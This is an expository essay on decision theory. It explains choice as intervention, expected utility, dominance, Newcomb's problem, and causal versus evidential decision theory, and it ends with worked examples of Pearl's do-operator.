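# Choosing an Action as an Intervention: How It Works in Decision Theory and How It Differs from Control

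## Acts, states, outcomes and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what each option will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its basic rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Several philosophers add that choosing an act is a kind of intervention. Roughly, the agent sets her act independently of its usual causes, such as her character and habits, so that it changes only things that causally depend on it. Intervention differs from control, which is the power to make an outcome match one's aim. Someone who bets on a coin toss intervenes on whether there is a bet, but she has no control over whether she wins it.

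Whether one thinks of a choice as an intervention makes little difference in most everyday decisions, but it matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Stating the puzzle precisely requires a few standard tools from decision theory.

### The decision table

The textbook chapter *Intervention* gives an example in which a friend flips a fair coin and offers Ann a bet on heads while the coin is in the air. If she bets, she wins a dollar on heads and loses a dollar on tails. If she does not bet, no money changes hands.

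| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | +1 | −1 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 |

The rows are *acts*, the options open to the agent. The columns are *states*, ways the world might be that the agent is unsure of and that her act does not affect. Each cell holds an *outcome*, the result of one act in one state. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them is true. Ann chooses only the row, but what she gets also depends on which state is true.

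The same facts fit into an equation. Write 1 for betting and 0 for not betting, 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then

$$\text{outcome} = \text{act} \times \text{state}.$$

If Ann stays out, the product is zero however the coin lands. If she bets, the coin toss determines the sign of the outcome.

### Probability and expected utility

Probability here means degree of belief, which philosophers also call credence. Ann's probability for heads is how confident she is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the coin will land heads. She knows the coin is fair, so her probability is 1/2.

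A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. The definition is

$$P(S \mid A) = \frac{P(S \wedge A)}{P(A)}, \quad \text{provided } P(A) \neq 0.$$

Conditional probability measures evidence, which may or may not come from a causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. As a numerical example, suppose Ann has a bent coin that lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and she finds the two equally likely. Her probability for heads on the second toss is 0.5. Her probability for heads on both tosses is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, so her probability for heads on the second toss given heads on the first is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. The probability rises because the first toss is evidence about which way the coin is bent, even though it has no effect on the second toss.

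*Utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. It need not follow money (a tenth million may add less than the first), but for Ann let one dollar be worth one unit. The *expected utility* of an act is then the average of the utilities in its row, with each cell weighted by the probability of its column:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i)\, U(A \wedge S_i).$$

For the coin this gives

$$EU(\text{bet}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0, \qquad EU(\text{do not bet}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.$$

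The two acts tie, so the rule permits either. If Ann instead gave heads a probability of *p*, the expected utility of betting would be *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.6, it is 0.2. She would still win or lose a dollar on any single toss, so she could lose a bet that was worth taking.

### Dominance, and a student who misuses it

An agent can sometimes choose without using probabilities. One act *dominates* another when it has the better outcome in every state. Neither of Ann's acts dominates, because betting is better under heads and worse under tails. If her friend offered to pay her two dollars on heads and one dollar on tails, betting would dominate, and Ann could accept without considering how the coin might land.

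Dominance reasoning goes wrong if the columns are badly chosen. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam, and who draws up this table of utilities:

| | Will pass | Will not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Do not study | 5 | −2 |

The bottom row is better in both columns, so the student concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a state, even though it depends on whether she studies. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Weighting each row by its own probabilities gives studying an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

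She could also redraw the table with better columns. *Intervention* explains that the difficulty of the exam can be a state if "difficult" describes how the instructor wrote the questions. How hard the student will find them can't be a state, because studying changes that. Studying can be the better choice in the new table, since there may be columns where she passes if she studies (utility 1) and fails if she doesn't (utility −2).

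Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, state that dominance reasoning is safe only if the probability of each column does not depend on which act the agent chooses. They explain that the statistician Leonard Savage's framework assigns probabilities to whole columns, so it cannot represent cases like the student's, where a column has a probability of 0.9 in one row and 0.2 in the other. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey handled such cases by adding a second table, which gives the probability of each state given each act.

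But "depend" is ambiguous. The student's chance of passing depends on her act because studying helps to cause passing. The bent coin's second toss depends on its first only in the sense that the first is evidence about it. Studying is both a cause of passing and evidence that the student will pass, so her case doesn't require us to decide which kind of dependence matters. Drawing the causes helps us find a case where the two kinds differ.

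### Causal graphs and common causes

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether Ann bets or how the coin lands. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop, because nothing is upstream of itself. If studying leads to passing and passing earns a prize, the graph is a chain:

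study → pass → prize

Ann's bet has a different shape, with two causes of one effect:

act → outcome ← state

A decision table normally assumes a causal graph with no arrow between the act and the state and no common cause of both.

When two variables do have a third behind them, that third variable is their *common cause*. Ice cream sales and drownings rise and fall together, although neither has any effect on the other. Hot weather sends people to the ice cream van and into the water. To see how the correlation arises, suppose that half of all days are hot, that sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones, and that someone drowns on 2% of hot days and 0.2% of cool ones. A day with high sales is then 90% likely to be hot, so the probability of a drowning on such a day is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 1.82%. On a day with low sales the same sum gives 0.38%. High sales go with nearly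 five times the risk, and yet closing every ice cream van in the country would save no one. Among hot days alone, sales make no difference to the probability of a drowning. All the evidence that they carry is evidence about the heat. (Not every correlation has a common cause behind it. Some are coincidences.)

An act can be one of two effects of a common cause. Schmidtz and Wright retell the philosopher Robert Nozick's case of Joe, who knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he notices that going into athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father, and so evidence that he will not get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose athletics for that reason, since nothing Joe does can alter who his father is. Most readers will probably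 agree. Joe's career and the disease are correlated through his genes, roughly as ice cream sales and drownings are correlated through hot weather.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in a 1969 essay. An agent faces a transparent box that holds \$1,000 and an opaque box that holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has an excellent record, and the agent knows all of this.

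| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Versions of the problem differ in their details. Schmidtz and Wright note that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, and that he gave the agent "enormous confidence" in the predictor but no figure for its accuracy. The puzzle doesn't require a perfect predictor. Schmidtz and Wright set the accuracy at 90%, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets it at 95%.

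Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who took only the opaque box got a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. They conclude that an agent who wants money should take only the opaque box.

The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already in the box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Either way, she gets \$1,000 more by taking both boxes.

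The second argument is dominance reasoning, so it is fair to ask whether the columns are sound. Schmidtz and Wright show that the problem also fits a table with different ones:

| | Prediction is correct | Prediction is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,000 | \$1,001,000 |

In this table neither act dominates, and anyone who thinks the prediction is very likely correct will want to take one box. But the agent's act affects whether the prediction is correct. If the predictor has forecast one box, taking both makes the forecast wrong. Correctness is therefore not a state in the sense that Ann's coin is. The act cannot affect which column of the first table is the true one, because the forecast has already been made, but it is very good evidence about which one is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that each side can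 therefore accuse the other of the student's mistake. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what to expect given that one performs it, and so favours one-boxing, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about and favours two-boxing.

Why should the act be evidence about a forecast that it did not cause? The answer in *Intervention* is a common cause. The predictor works from information about the agent's character, and the agent's character also shapes what she does:

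character → prediction → outcome

character → act → outcome

The two lines belong to one graph, in which *character* and *outcome* each appear once. Taking one box is evidence of a one-boxing character, which is evidence of a one-box forecast, which is evidence of a million dollars. The inference from ice cream to heat to drowning is of the same kind. The payoff table leaves out character and looks just like the table for Ann's bet. *Intervention* suggests that, with the common cause drawn in, the problem is not a legitimate decision problem as it stands, because the act and the state are no longer independent.

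On the graph, Newcomb's problem looks much like Joe's, yet many people who would think Joe foolish for choosing athletics would take only one box and give up the thousand dollars. The money may explain the difference. The two-boxer's position is also awkward. As Stern points out in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, it is uncontroversial that the agent should expect to be better off if she one-boxes, but highly controversial whether she should one-box.

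Professional philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 1,071 respondents gave an answer on it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of them accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The figures total 101% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Another 714 people, 40% of all survey participants, skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough.

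More facts about the boxes might not settle the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers. Both can accept that the act has no effect on the opaque box's contents but is excellent evidence of them. They disagree about what the agent should treat her choice as changing and what she should hold fixed as she decides. She can treat her act as a product of her character, so that the forecast varies with it, or as something she sets now, while her character and the forecast stay the same.

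## How a choice narrows the possibilities when the state is already settled

*Intervention* compares choosing to selecting a row in a table whose column is already fixed. It likens the world to another agent, one that "has already selected which column in a table is true", although the person choosing does not know which. She selects a row and then learns the outcome where it meets that column. The textbook uses this picture to correct the tempting thought that intervening means shaping the world to one's will.

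Describing the world as selecting something is a metaphor, and Ann's coin is still in the air when she chooses whether to bet. The idea can also be stated exactly, without the metaphor.

### Choosing a row and learning a column

Take every pair of an act and a state. Ann has four:

(bet, heads), (bet, tails), (no bet, heads), (no bet, tails).

Exactly one of these pairs will turn out to be how things are. Choosing to bet strikes out the two pairs that contain "no bet". Learning that the coin landed heads strikes out the two that contain "tails". Together they leave only (bet, heads), where she wins a dollar. In general, if $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acts and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states, the possibilities are all the pairs in $\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{S}$. Choosing act *a* keeps the row $R_a$, learning state *s* keeps the column $C_s$, and the two have one cell in common:

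$$R_a = \{(a, s') : s' \in \mathcal{S}\}, \qquad C_s = \{(a', s) : a' \in \mathcal{A}\}, \qquad R_a \cap C_s = \{(a, s)\}.$$

Choosing differs from learning, even though the two look the same when written this way. Ann's choice makes it true that she bets, whereas seeing heads does not make the coin land heads. When Ann chooses to bet, her probability for heads also stays at 1/2, so the two remaining pairs have a probability of 1/2 each. When she sees heads, that probability rises to 1, and her probabilities for other things may change too. If the coin is bent, for example, she should also become more confident that it will land heads next time.

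Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, illustrates the difference with an economist, Alex, who is considering bets on whether a Mr Kane earns more than \$100,000 a year. In one case, Alex has observed that Mr Kane earned a college degree through his own choice and ability. In the other, Alex has forced him to get one, whatever his wishes or abilities. Schenone gives no figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose that half of all people have high ability, that 80% of them get a degree if left to themselves, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that a degree holder has a 70% chance of high earnings if his ability is high and a 20% chance if it isn't. If Alex observes a degree, Mr Kane is 80% likely to have high ability, and his chance of high earnings is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. If Alex forces the degree on him, Alex learns nothing about his ability, and the chance is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 ×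 0.2 = 45%. At even odds, Alex should bet on high earnings in the first case and against them in the second.

Schenone builds this difference into a formal model. The decision maker first picks a policy, which sets the values of some variables and leaves the rest to nature. She then bets on the rest. A policy of sending Mr Kane to college fixes his education, which reduces the possibilities from all combinations of ability, education and earnings to all combinations of ability and earnings. Betting reduces Ann's four pairs to two in much the same way.

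David Lewis, who helped develop causal decision theory, defined an agent's options as the propositions she can make true at will, provided she can't do the same for anything more specific. Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that if he can raise his hand at will, he can also make it true that he raises his hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, which is more specific. Ann's bet raises the same problem. If the coin is going to land heads, betting makes it true that she bets and the coin lands heads. One reply is to ask what she can make true in every state. She can make "Ann bets" true however the coin lands, but she can make "Ann bets and the coin lands heads" true only in one of the two columns. By this test, her options are the table's rows, not its cells.

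### What makes a state settled

A state is *settled* if it is the same whichever act the agent chooses. It doesn't have to lie in the past or be something anyone could have observed, although the word "already" in the textbook's picture and talk of revealing the state might suggest otherwise.

Suppose Ann's friend asks her to bet first and tosses the coin afterwards. Nothing has happened to the coin when she chooses, but if her bet has no effect on the toss, the coin will land the same way whether she bets or not, and her table stays as it was. Things would be different if the friend hated losing and could toss heads or tails at will. Betting would then make tails more likely, and the columns would no longer be settled. (If the friend won't bother to toss unless Ann bets, "heads" and "tails" don't cover every possibility. The columns should then be "would land heads if tossed" and "would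 land tails if tossed".)

Another person's decision can also be settled before they make it. *Intervention* gives the example of someone deciding whether to work at home or play frisbee in the park, where a person called Annoying Guy may turn up.

| | Annoying Guy stays home | Annoying Guy shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 2 | 0 |
| Go to the park | 3 | 1 |

If the two of them decide at the same moment and neither can see what the other is doing, she can treat his decision as a state because hers has no effect on it, even though he doesn't decide before she does. Going to the park is then better by 1 in both columns. If he were waiting to follow her, where he went would depend on what she did, and she would need a different table.

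A chancy process is the hardest of these cases. Suppose Ann can bet on whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, and nothing determines in advance whether it will. She does not bet, and the atom decays. One might say it would also have decayed if she had bet, since her bet wouldn't have interfered with it. But one might also say that the process would have had to happen afresh, and that there is no fact about how it would have gone. Even then, the atom's chance of decaying is settled, and it is the same whether she bets or not. The columns can therefore list the possible chances instead of the possible results.

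Being in the past doesn't guarantee that something is settled, either. Ann posted a letter to her brother yesterday. Whether it was her last letter to him depends on whether she writes to him again, even though it sounds like a fact about yesterday. Knowing a state doesn't affect whether it is settled. If the friend peeks at the coin and Ann does not, the state is as settled as before. If Ann peeks too, she has no uncertainty left and needs only one column.

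### Studying, partying and the four ways to pass

The student who misused dominance used "pass" and "fail" as her columns, but neither was settled. Choosing a row should not change the columns' probabilities, but she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and only 20% if she spends the evening at a party, the alternative in *Intervention*.

What is settled is how passing depends on studying. There are four ways it could do so, and each can have its own column, with the same utilities as before:

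| | Pass either way | Pass only if she studies | Pass only if she parties | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Party | 5 | −2 | 5 | −2 |

Dominance no longer applies, because studying is better by 3 if she will pass only by studying. To work out what she should do, suppose she gives no probability to passing only if she parties. (It could happen, say, if she would study the wrong chapters and meet someone at the party who knew the right ones.) Her chance of passing after a party must then come entirely from "pass either way", so that column has a probability of 0.2. "Pass only if she studies" has 0.7, which brings her chance of passing after studying to 0.9, and "fail either way" has the remaining 0.1. The expected utilities are

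$$EU(\text{study}) = 0.2(1) + 0.7(1) + 0.1(-8) = 0.1,$$

$$EU(\text{party}) = 0.2(5) + 0.7(-2) + 0.1(-2) = -0.6.$$

These are the same values we got by giving each row of the old table its own probabilities. Including the strange column need not change them. If she gave the four columns probabilities of 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08, her chances of passing would still be 0.9 and 0.2, so the expected utilities would still be 0.1 and −0.6. She needs to know how likely she is to pass under each act, but not exactly how the probability divides among the four columns.

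In the repaired table, unlike the textbook's, knowing the outcome doesn't always reveal which column was true. Ann knows the column once she has made her bet and collected her dollar. But if the student studies and passes, she can't tell whether she would have passed anyway. Her choice and result fit two columns, "pass either way" and "pass only if she studies", and she may never learn which was true.

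The same method works for any number of acts and results. With *m* acts and *n* possible results, the table has $n^m$ columns, because each act can have any of the *n* results. If the student could also go to bed early, the table would have 2³ = 8 columns. Most real tables are much smaller because the agent can rule out most of the combinations.

### From Savage's states to dependency hypotheses

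In Leonard Savage's framework, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Ann's bet assigns winning a dollar to heads and losing a dollar to tails. One can also read the table by column, so that each state assigns an outcome to each act. The state "pass only if she studies" assigns passing to studying and failing to partying. Savage's approach works only with states that the acts do not affect, and reading by column gives a general way to find them, which is to list what would happen if the agent did each act.

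Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, base their theory on conditionals of this sort. They think that someone who faces a major decision should consider propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". Each of the student's four columns is a pair of such conditionals, one for studying and one for partying. Gibbard and Harper weight the value of each outcome by the probability of the conditional that links it to the act. With □→ for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...", the formula is

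$$U(A) = \sum_i P(A\ \square\!\!\rightarrow O_i)\, V(O_i).$$

The student's probability for "if I were to study, I would pass" is 0.9, the total probability of the two columns in which it is true. The formula therefore gives studying a value of 0.1 again.

Conditionals also give a test of whether a state is settled. As Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reports it, Gibbard and Harper count a state *S* as causally independent of the choice between acts *A* and *B* if and only if

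$$(A\ \square\!\!\rightarrow S) \leftrightarrow (B\ \square\!\!\rightarrow S).$$

The condition is that *S* would hold if the agent did *A* exactly when it would hold if she did *B*. "The student passes" meets this condition if she would pass either way or fail either way. She is 70% confident that the statement does not meet it.

The result of the test depends on how "would" is read. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep who says that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. This sounds true, although getting up early does not cause anyone to have gone to bed early. Philosophers call such a reading *backtracking*, because it reasons from an event back to what must have led up to it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, finds both a backtracking and a non-backtracking reading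 in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that someone has taken both boxes and received \$1,000. One can say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have a million dollars, or that the prediction would still have been the same and she would have nothing. Causal decision theory needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice affects. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals always work like this but allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that theirs do.

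Lewis used a more general notion, the *dependency hypothesis*. As *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* explains, each such hypothesis states in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent her present acts would affect, and in what way. Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true, so they can serve as columns, and Lewis's formula for expected utility uses them that way. If there is always a fact about what would result from each act, a dependency hypothesis can be a list of conditionals, one per act. The student's four columns are then her four dependency hypotheses, provided that she cares only about whether she parties and whether she passes.

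Lewis did not think that there is always such a fact, and Gallow shows what goes wrong if there isn't. Suppose someone offers to sell you, for \$100, a bet that pays \$1 if a coin lands heads. You should refuse, since you would lose either \$99 or \$100. But suppose that, because the toss is chancy, it is false that you would lose \$99 if you took the bet and also false that you would lose \$100. Each conditional then has a probability of zero, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the bet an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing, and permits you to take it.

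Lewis's solution was to put chances into the conditionals. It may be true that if you took the bet, you would have a 50% chance of losing \$99 and a 50% chance of losing \$100, which gives the bet an expected value of −\$99.50. The same treatment works for the radioactive atom, with columns for chances rather than results. But even chances may not always be settled. Gallow quotes an example from the philosopher James Joyce, who asks us to imagine having one more child than we ever actually have. What is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce thinks there is no answer, because the facts don't make any particular figure reasonable. Lewis had misgivings about his own assumption, apparently for similar reasons.

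Brian Skyrms, another founder of causal decision theory, thought conditionals were too ambiguous to base a theory on. His hypotheses describe "the factors outside our influence at the time of decision" that are causally relevant to the outcome. In the student's case, these might include how much she already knows and how hard the instructor made the questions. Together with her act, they determine her chance of passing. Skyrms's columns therefore contain the circumstances that make the conditionals in Lewis's columns true. Gallow proves that the two theories rank acts the same way under fairly mild assumptions, including that the agent has no special evidence about the future, such as a crystal ball's predictions.

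### What the table records about causes

*Intervention* describes choosing as having a causal effect on the world. If the student studies, her brain will contain information that it would not have contained if she had partied. "Narrowing the possibilities" may seem a weak description of such an act, because crossing items off a list changes only the list.

The table represents such effects as differences between cells in the same column. In the column for the state where the student will pass only if she studies, her two cells are 1 and −2. The state is the same in both, so the difference must be due to the act. An act has influence over an outcome if, in at least one column, a different act would give a different outcome. Choosing an act narrows the list of possibilities, and the cells show what that act would do in each state.

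The table leaves out one kind of causal fact. Gallow discusses a case in which you want a window broken and someone else has just thrown a rock at it. If you do nothing, that rock will break the window. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window breaks in both rows of your table, which differ only in the effort you would waste by throwing. Gallow distinguishes *token causation*, in which one event brings about another, from *causal influence*, in which what you do makes a difference to what happens. He thinks token causation matters for blame (if you throw, you should pay for the window) and causal decision theory is about causal influence. If he is right, a table that records only influence contains everything the theory needs.

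### Causal and evidential independence

So far "settled" has meant that the act has no causal effect on the state. States can also be independent of acts in another sense. A state is *evidentially independent* of the acts if learning which act the agent performs would not change its probability, so that

$$P(S \mid A) = P(S) \quad \text{for every act } A.$$

According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential and causal decision theory can use the same formula for expected utility. They differ in whether the columns must be evidentially or causally independent of the acts. Lewis chose causal independence, and Gallow quotes him as calling dependency hypotheses act-independent "in a causal sense, though not necessarily in the probabilistic sense".

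The choice between evidential and causal dependence often makes no practical difference. In notes for a talk, Joyce explains that acts are typically evidence for outcomes only to the extent that they help bring about or prevent them. For example, Ann's coin is evidentially and causally independent of her bet, and the student's passing depends on her studying in both senses.

To separate the two, *Intervention* returns to the frisbee game and supposes that the agent and Annoying Guy are identical twins with very similar characters. His decision is still causally independent of hers. Whatever her probability *q* that he stays home, staying home has an expected utility of 2*q* and going to the park has 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1, so she should go. But her choice is now evidence about his. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will do the same thing, whichever she chooses. Given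 that she stays home, her expected utility is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Given that she goes, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. By this calculation she should stay home, and this holds whenever the chance that they match is above 75%.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure and can be set out in two tables. If the columns are the possible forecasts, they are causally but not evidentially independent of the agent's act. If the columns are "prediction is correct" and "prediction is mistaken", they are evidentially but not causally independent of it. For example, if the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, learning what the agent does tells us nothing about whether the forecast was correct, although her act helps to determine whether it was.

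The row-and-column picture can't settle Newcomb's problem because it assumes that choosing a row leaves the probabilities of the columns unchanged. When the columns are the forecasts, a one-boxer who follows evidential decision theory denies that assumption. A causal decision theorist can still use the picture to represent her own view. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, treats the possible contents of the opaque box as two dependency hypotheses. Either the box is empty and taking only that box would yield nothing, or it contains a million dollars and taking only that box would yield a million. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but her act has no effect on which it is, so both are settled in the causal sense. They can therefore serve as the columns of a legitimate decision table, in which taking both boxes dominates.

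In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis defends causal independence by arguing that a theory without it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which people act to get good news about things they can't affect. Evidential decision theorists argue that their own notion, evidential independence, is much clearer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that it has a simple definition in terms of probabilities, whereas many philosophers have found causation obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. This argument is weaker in the cases under dispute, because both sides agree about what causes what there, including that taking a box does not put money in it.

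A more serious difficulty is that an agent who chooses also learns what she has chosen. Suppose a woman facing Newcomb's problem gives the million a probability of 50%, takes both boxes, and pauses before opening them. The predictor is 90% accurate, so she should now be only 10% confident that the million is there. Once she knows that she has taken both boxes, the conditional "if I were to take both boxes, I would get \$1,001,000" is true exactly when the million is there, so she should now give it 10% too. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this is a general problem for causal decision theories that use conditionals, because an agent's probabilities for conditionals about her own act collapse into evidential probabilities once she updates on having performed it.

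So an agent's beliefs about the states can change once she has acted. When causal decision theorists say that choosing doesn't change the probabilities of the states, they must mean that she should compare her acts using the probabilities she has before she learns which one she performs. An evidential decision theorist will ask why she should ignore a belief she knows she is about to have. The causal decision theorist can answer that the new belief would be about the contents of a box, which neither act can change, and that whether her probability is 10% or 50%, she is \$1,000 better off taking both boxes than she would have been taking one.

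## What an intervention is

Causal decision theorists want to suppose that an act is performed without treating it as evidence about its causes. Statisticians and computer scientists who study cause and effect face the same task and have developed exact methods for it.

The usual illustration is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also makes a storm more likely:

needle ← air pressure → storm

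Someone who sees a barometer's needle fall should become more confident that a storm is coming. If she instead opens the case and pushes the needle down to the same place with her finger, its position is not evidence about the weather. Pushing the needle is an intervention because it sets the needle's position independently of the air pressure. It affects neither the air pressure nor the storm, so she should be no more confident than before that a storm is coming.

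### Pearl's do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this idea into a procedure. It starts from a causal graph and an equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. To set a variable X to the value x, written do(X = x):

1. Delete every arrow that points into X.
2. Replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Keep every other equation as it was.
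4. Work out the values of the other variables again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates an intervention with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level sets the flame (if someone presses the igniter), and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. On a scale where 1 is low and 3 is high, a knob at 3 gives a flame of 3 and well-done meat. If someone then sets the flame to 1 by some means other than the knob, the meat comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay at 3. A cook who only saw a flame of 1 on a normally working grill, however, could infer that the knob was at 1.

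The third step assumes that one can disrupt the mechanism behind one variable without disturbing the other mechanisms. If lighting the grill by other means also melted the gas pipe, do(flame = 1) would be a poor model of what happened.

The procedure also works with probabilities. Each variable then has a conditional probability given its direct causes, or *parents*, instead of an equation. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete set of values:

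$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_1 \mid pa_1) \times P(x_2 \mid pa_2) \times \cdots \times P(x_n \mid pa_n),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$. To set $X_j$ to $b$, one leaves out the factor for $X_j$ and puts $b$ wherever $X_j$ appears as a parent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the result as

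$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, x_{j+1}, \ldots, x_n \mid do(X_j = b)) = \prod_{i \neq j} P(x_i \mid pa_i).$$

This is the *truncated factorisation*, in which ∏ multiplies the factors for every variable except $X_j$. The missing factor described the influence of $X_j$'s usual causes, which no longer affect it. For the barometer, with *z* for pressure, *x* for the needle and *y* for the storm, the full product is $P(z)P(x \mid z)P(y \mid z)$. Setting the needle leaves $P(z)P(y \mid z)$, and summing over the possible pressures gives $P(y)$, the storm's original probability.

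We can also put the difference between seeing and setting as a difference in what one divides by. Let *v* be a complete set of values in which X = x. Provided that none of the divisors is zero,

$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{P(v)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(v \mid do(x)) = \frac{P(v)}{P(x \mid pa_X)}.$$

Conditioning divides the probability of every such *v* by the same number, so their relative odds stay the same. Intervening divides by a larger number where the usual causes made *x* more likely, which cancels the advantage those causes gave. If X has no parents, the two formulas are the same.

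According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, do(X = x) is not an event in the original probability space, although it is written where a condition normally goes. One therefore can't apply the usual ratio definition of conditional probability to it, and needs the graph to calculate probabilities under the intervention.

### An infection that makes people adore cats

Everitt and colleagues discuss a decision problem about a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Here is a simple version of the infection, with made-up numbers. Let T mean that a person is infected and A that she adores cats. The graph is T → A, with

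$$P(T) = 0.2, \qquad P(A \mid T) = 0.9, \qquad P(A \mid \neg T) = 0.3.$$

Among 1,000 people, we should expect 200 to be infected, and 180 of those to adore cats. We should also expect 240 of the 800 uninfected people to adore cats.

| | Adores cats | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not infected | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

If we learn that someone adores cats, we look only at the first column, where 180 of the 420 people are infected. If we learn that she doesn't, we look at the second, where 20 of the 580 are:

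$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{180}{420} \approx 0.43, \qquad P(T \mid \neg A) = \frac{20}{580} \approx 0.03.$$

Now suppose that a hypnotist makes all 1,000 people adore cats, whether or not they are infected. There are still 200 infected people, and everyone is now in the first column, so a cat lover has a 20% chance of being infected. If the hypnotist makes everyone indifferent to cats instead, the chance is again 20%. The truncated factorisation gives the same answer. The full product is P(T)P(A | T), and deleting the factor for A leaves P(T):

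$$P(T \mid do(A)) = P(T \mid do(\neg A)) = P(T) = 0.2.$$

Dividing works too. The probability of being infected and adoring cats is 0.18, and 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

The hypnotist does affect the things that adoring cats causes, such as scratches. Suppose that, whether or not they are infected, 50% of cat lovers and 10% of other people get scratched in a given month. Making everyone adore cats then raises the chance of a scratch to 50%.

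These answers depend on the direction of the arrow. The same table could describe a world where the infection doesn't affect how people feel about cats, but people who adore cats catch it from them. The graph would then be A → T. Adoring cats would have no parents, so P(T | do(A)) would equal P(T | A), and the hypnotist would raise the infection rate to 43%. A survey of the 1,000 people would produce the same table in both worlds. For this reason, as Everitt and colleagues note, the do-operator is defined only once someone has specified a causal graph.

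### A variable for the intervention

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed a framework that treats the intervention as a further variable. We can add a variable I to the cat example, with an arrow into A:

T → A ← I

When I is "off", people's feelings about cats have their usual causes. When I is "set A", everyone adores cats regardless of infection. Intervening then becomes ordinary conditioning in a larger graph. If I is off, Bayes' rule gives

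$$P(T \mid A, I = \text{off}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.43,$$

and if the hypnotist has been at work, it gives

$$P(T \mid A, I = \text{set } A) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.2.$$

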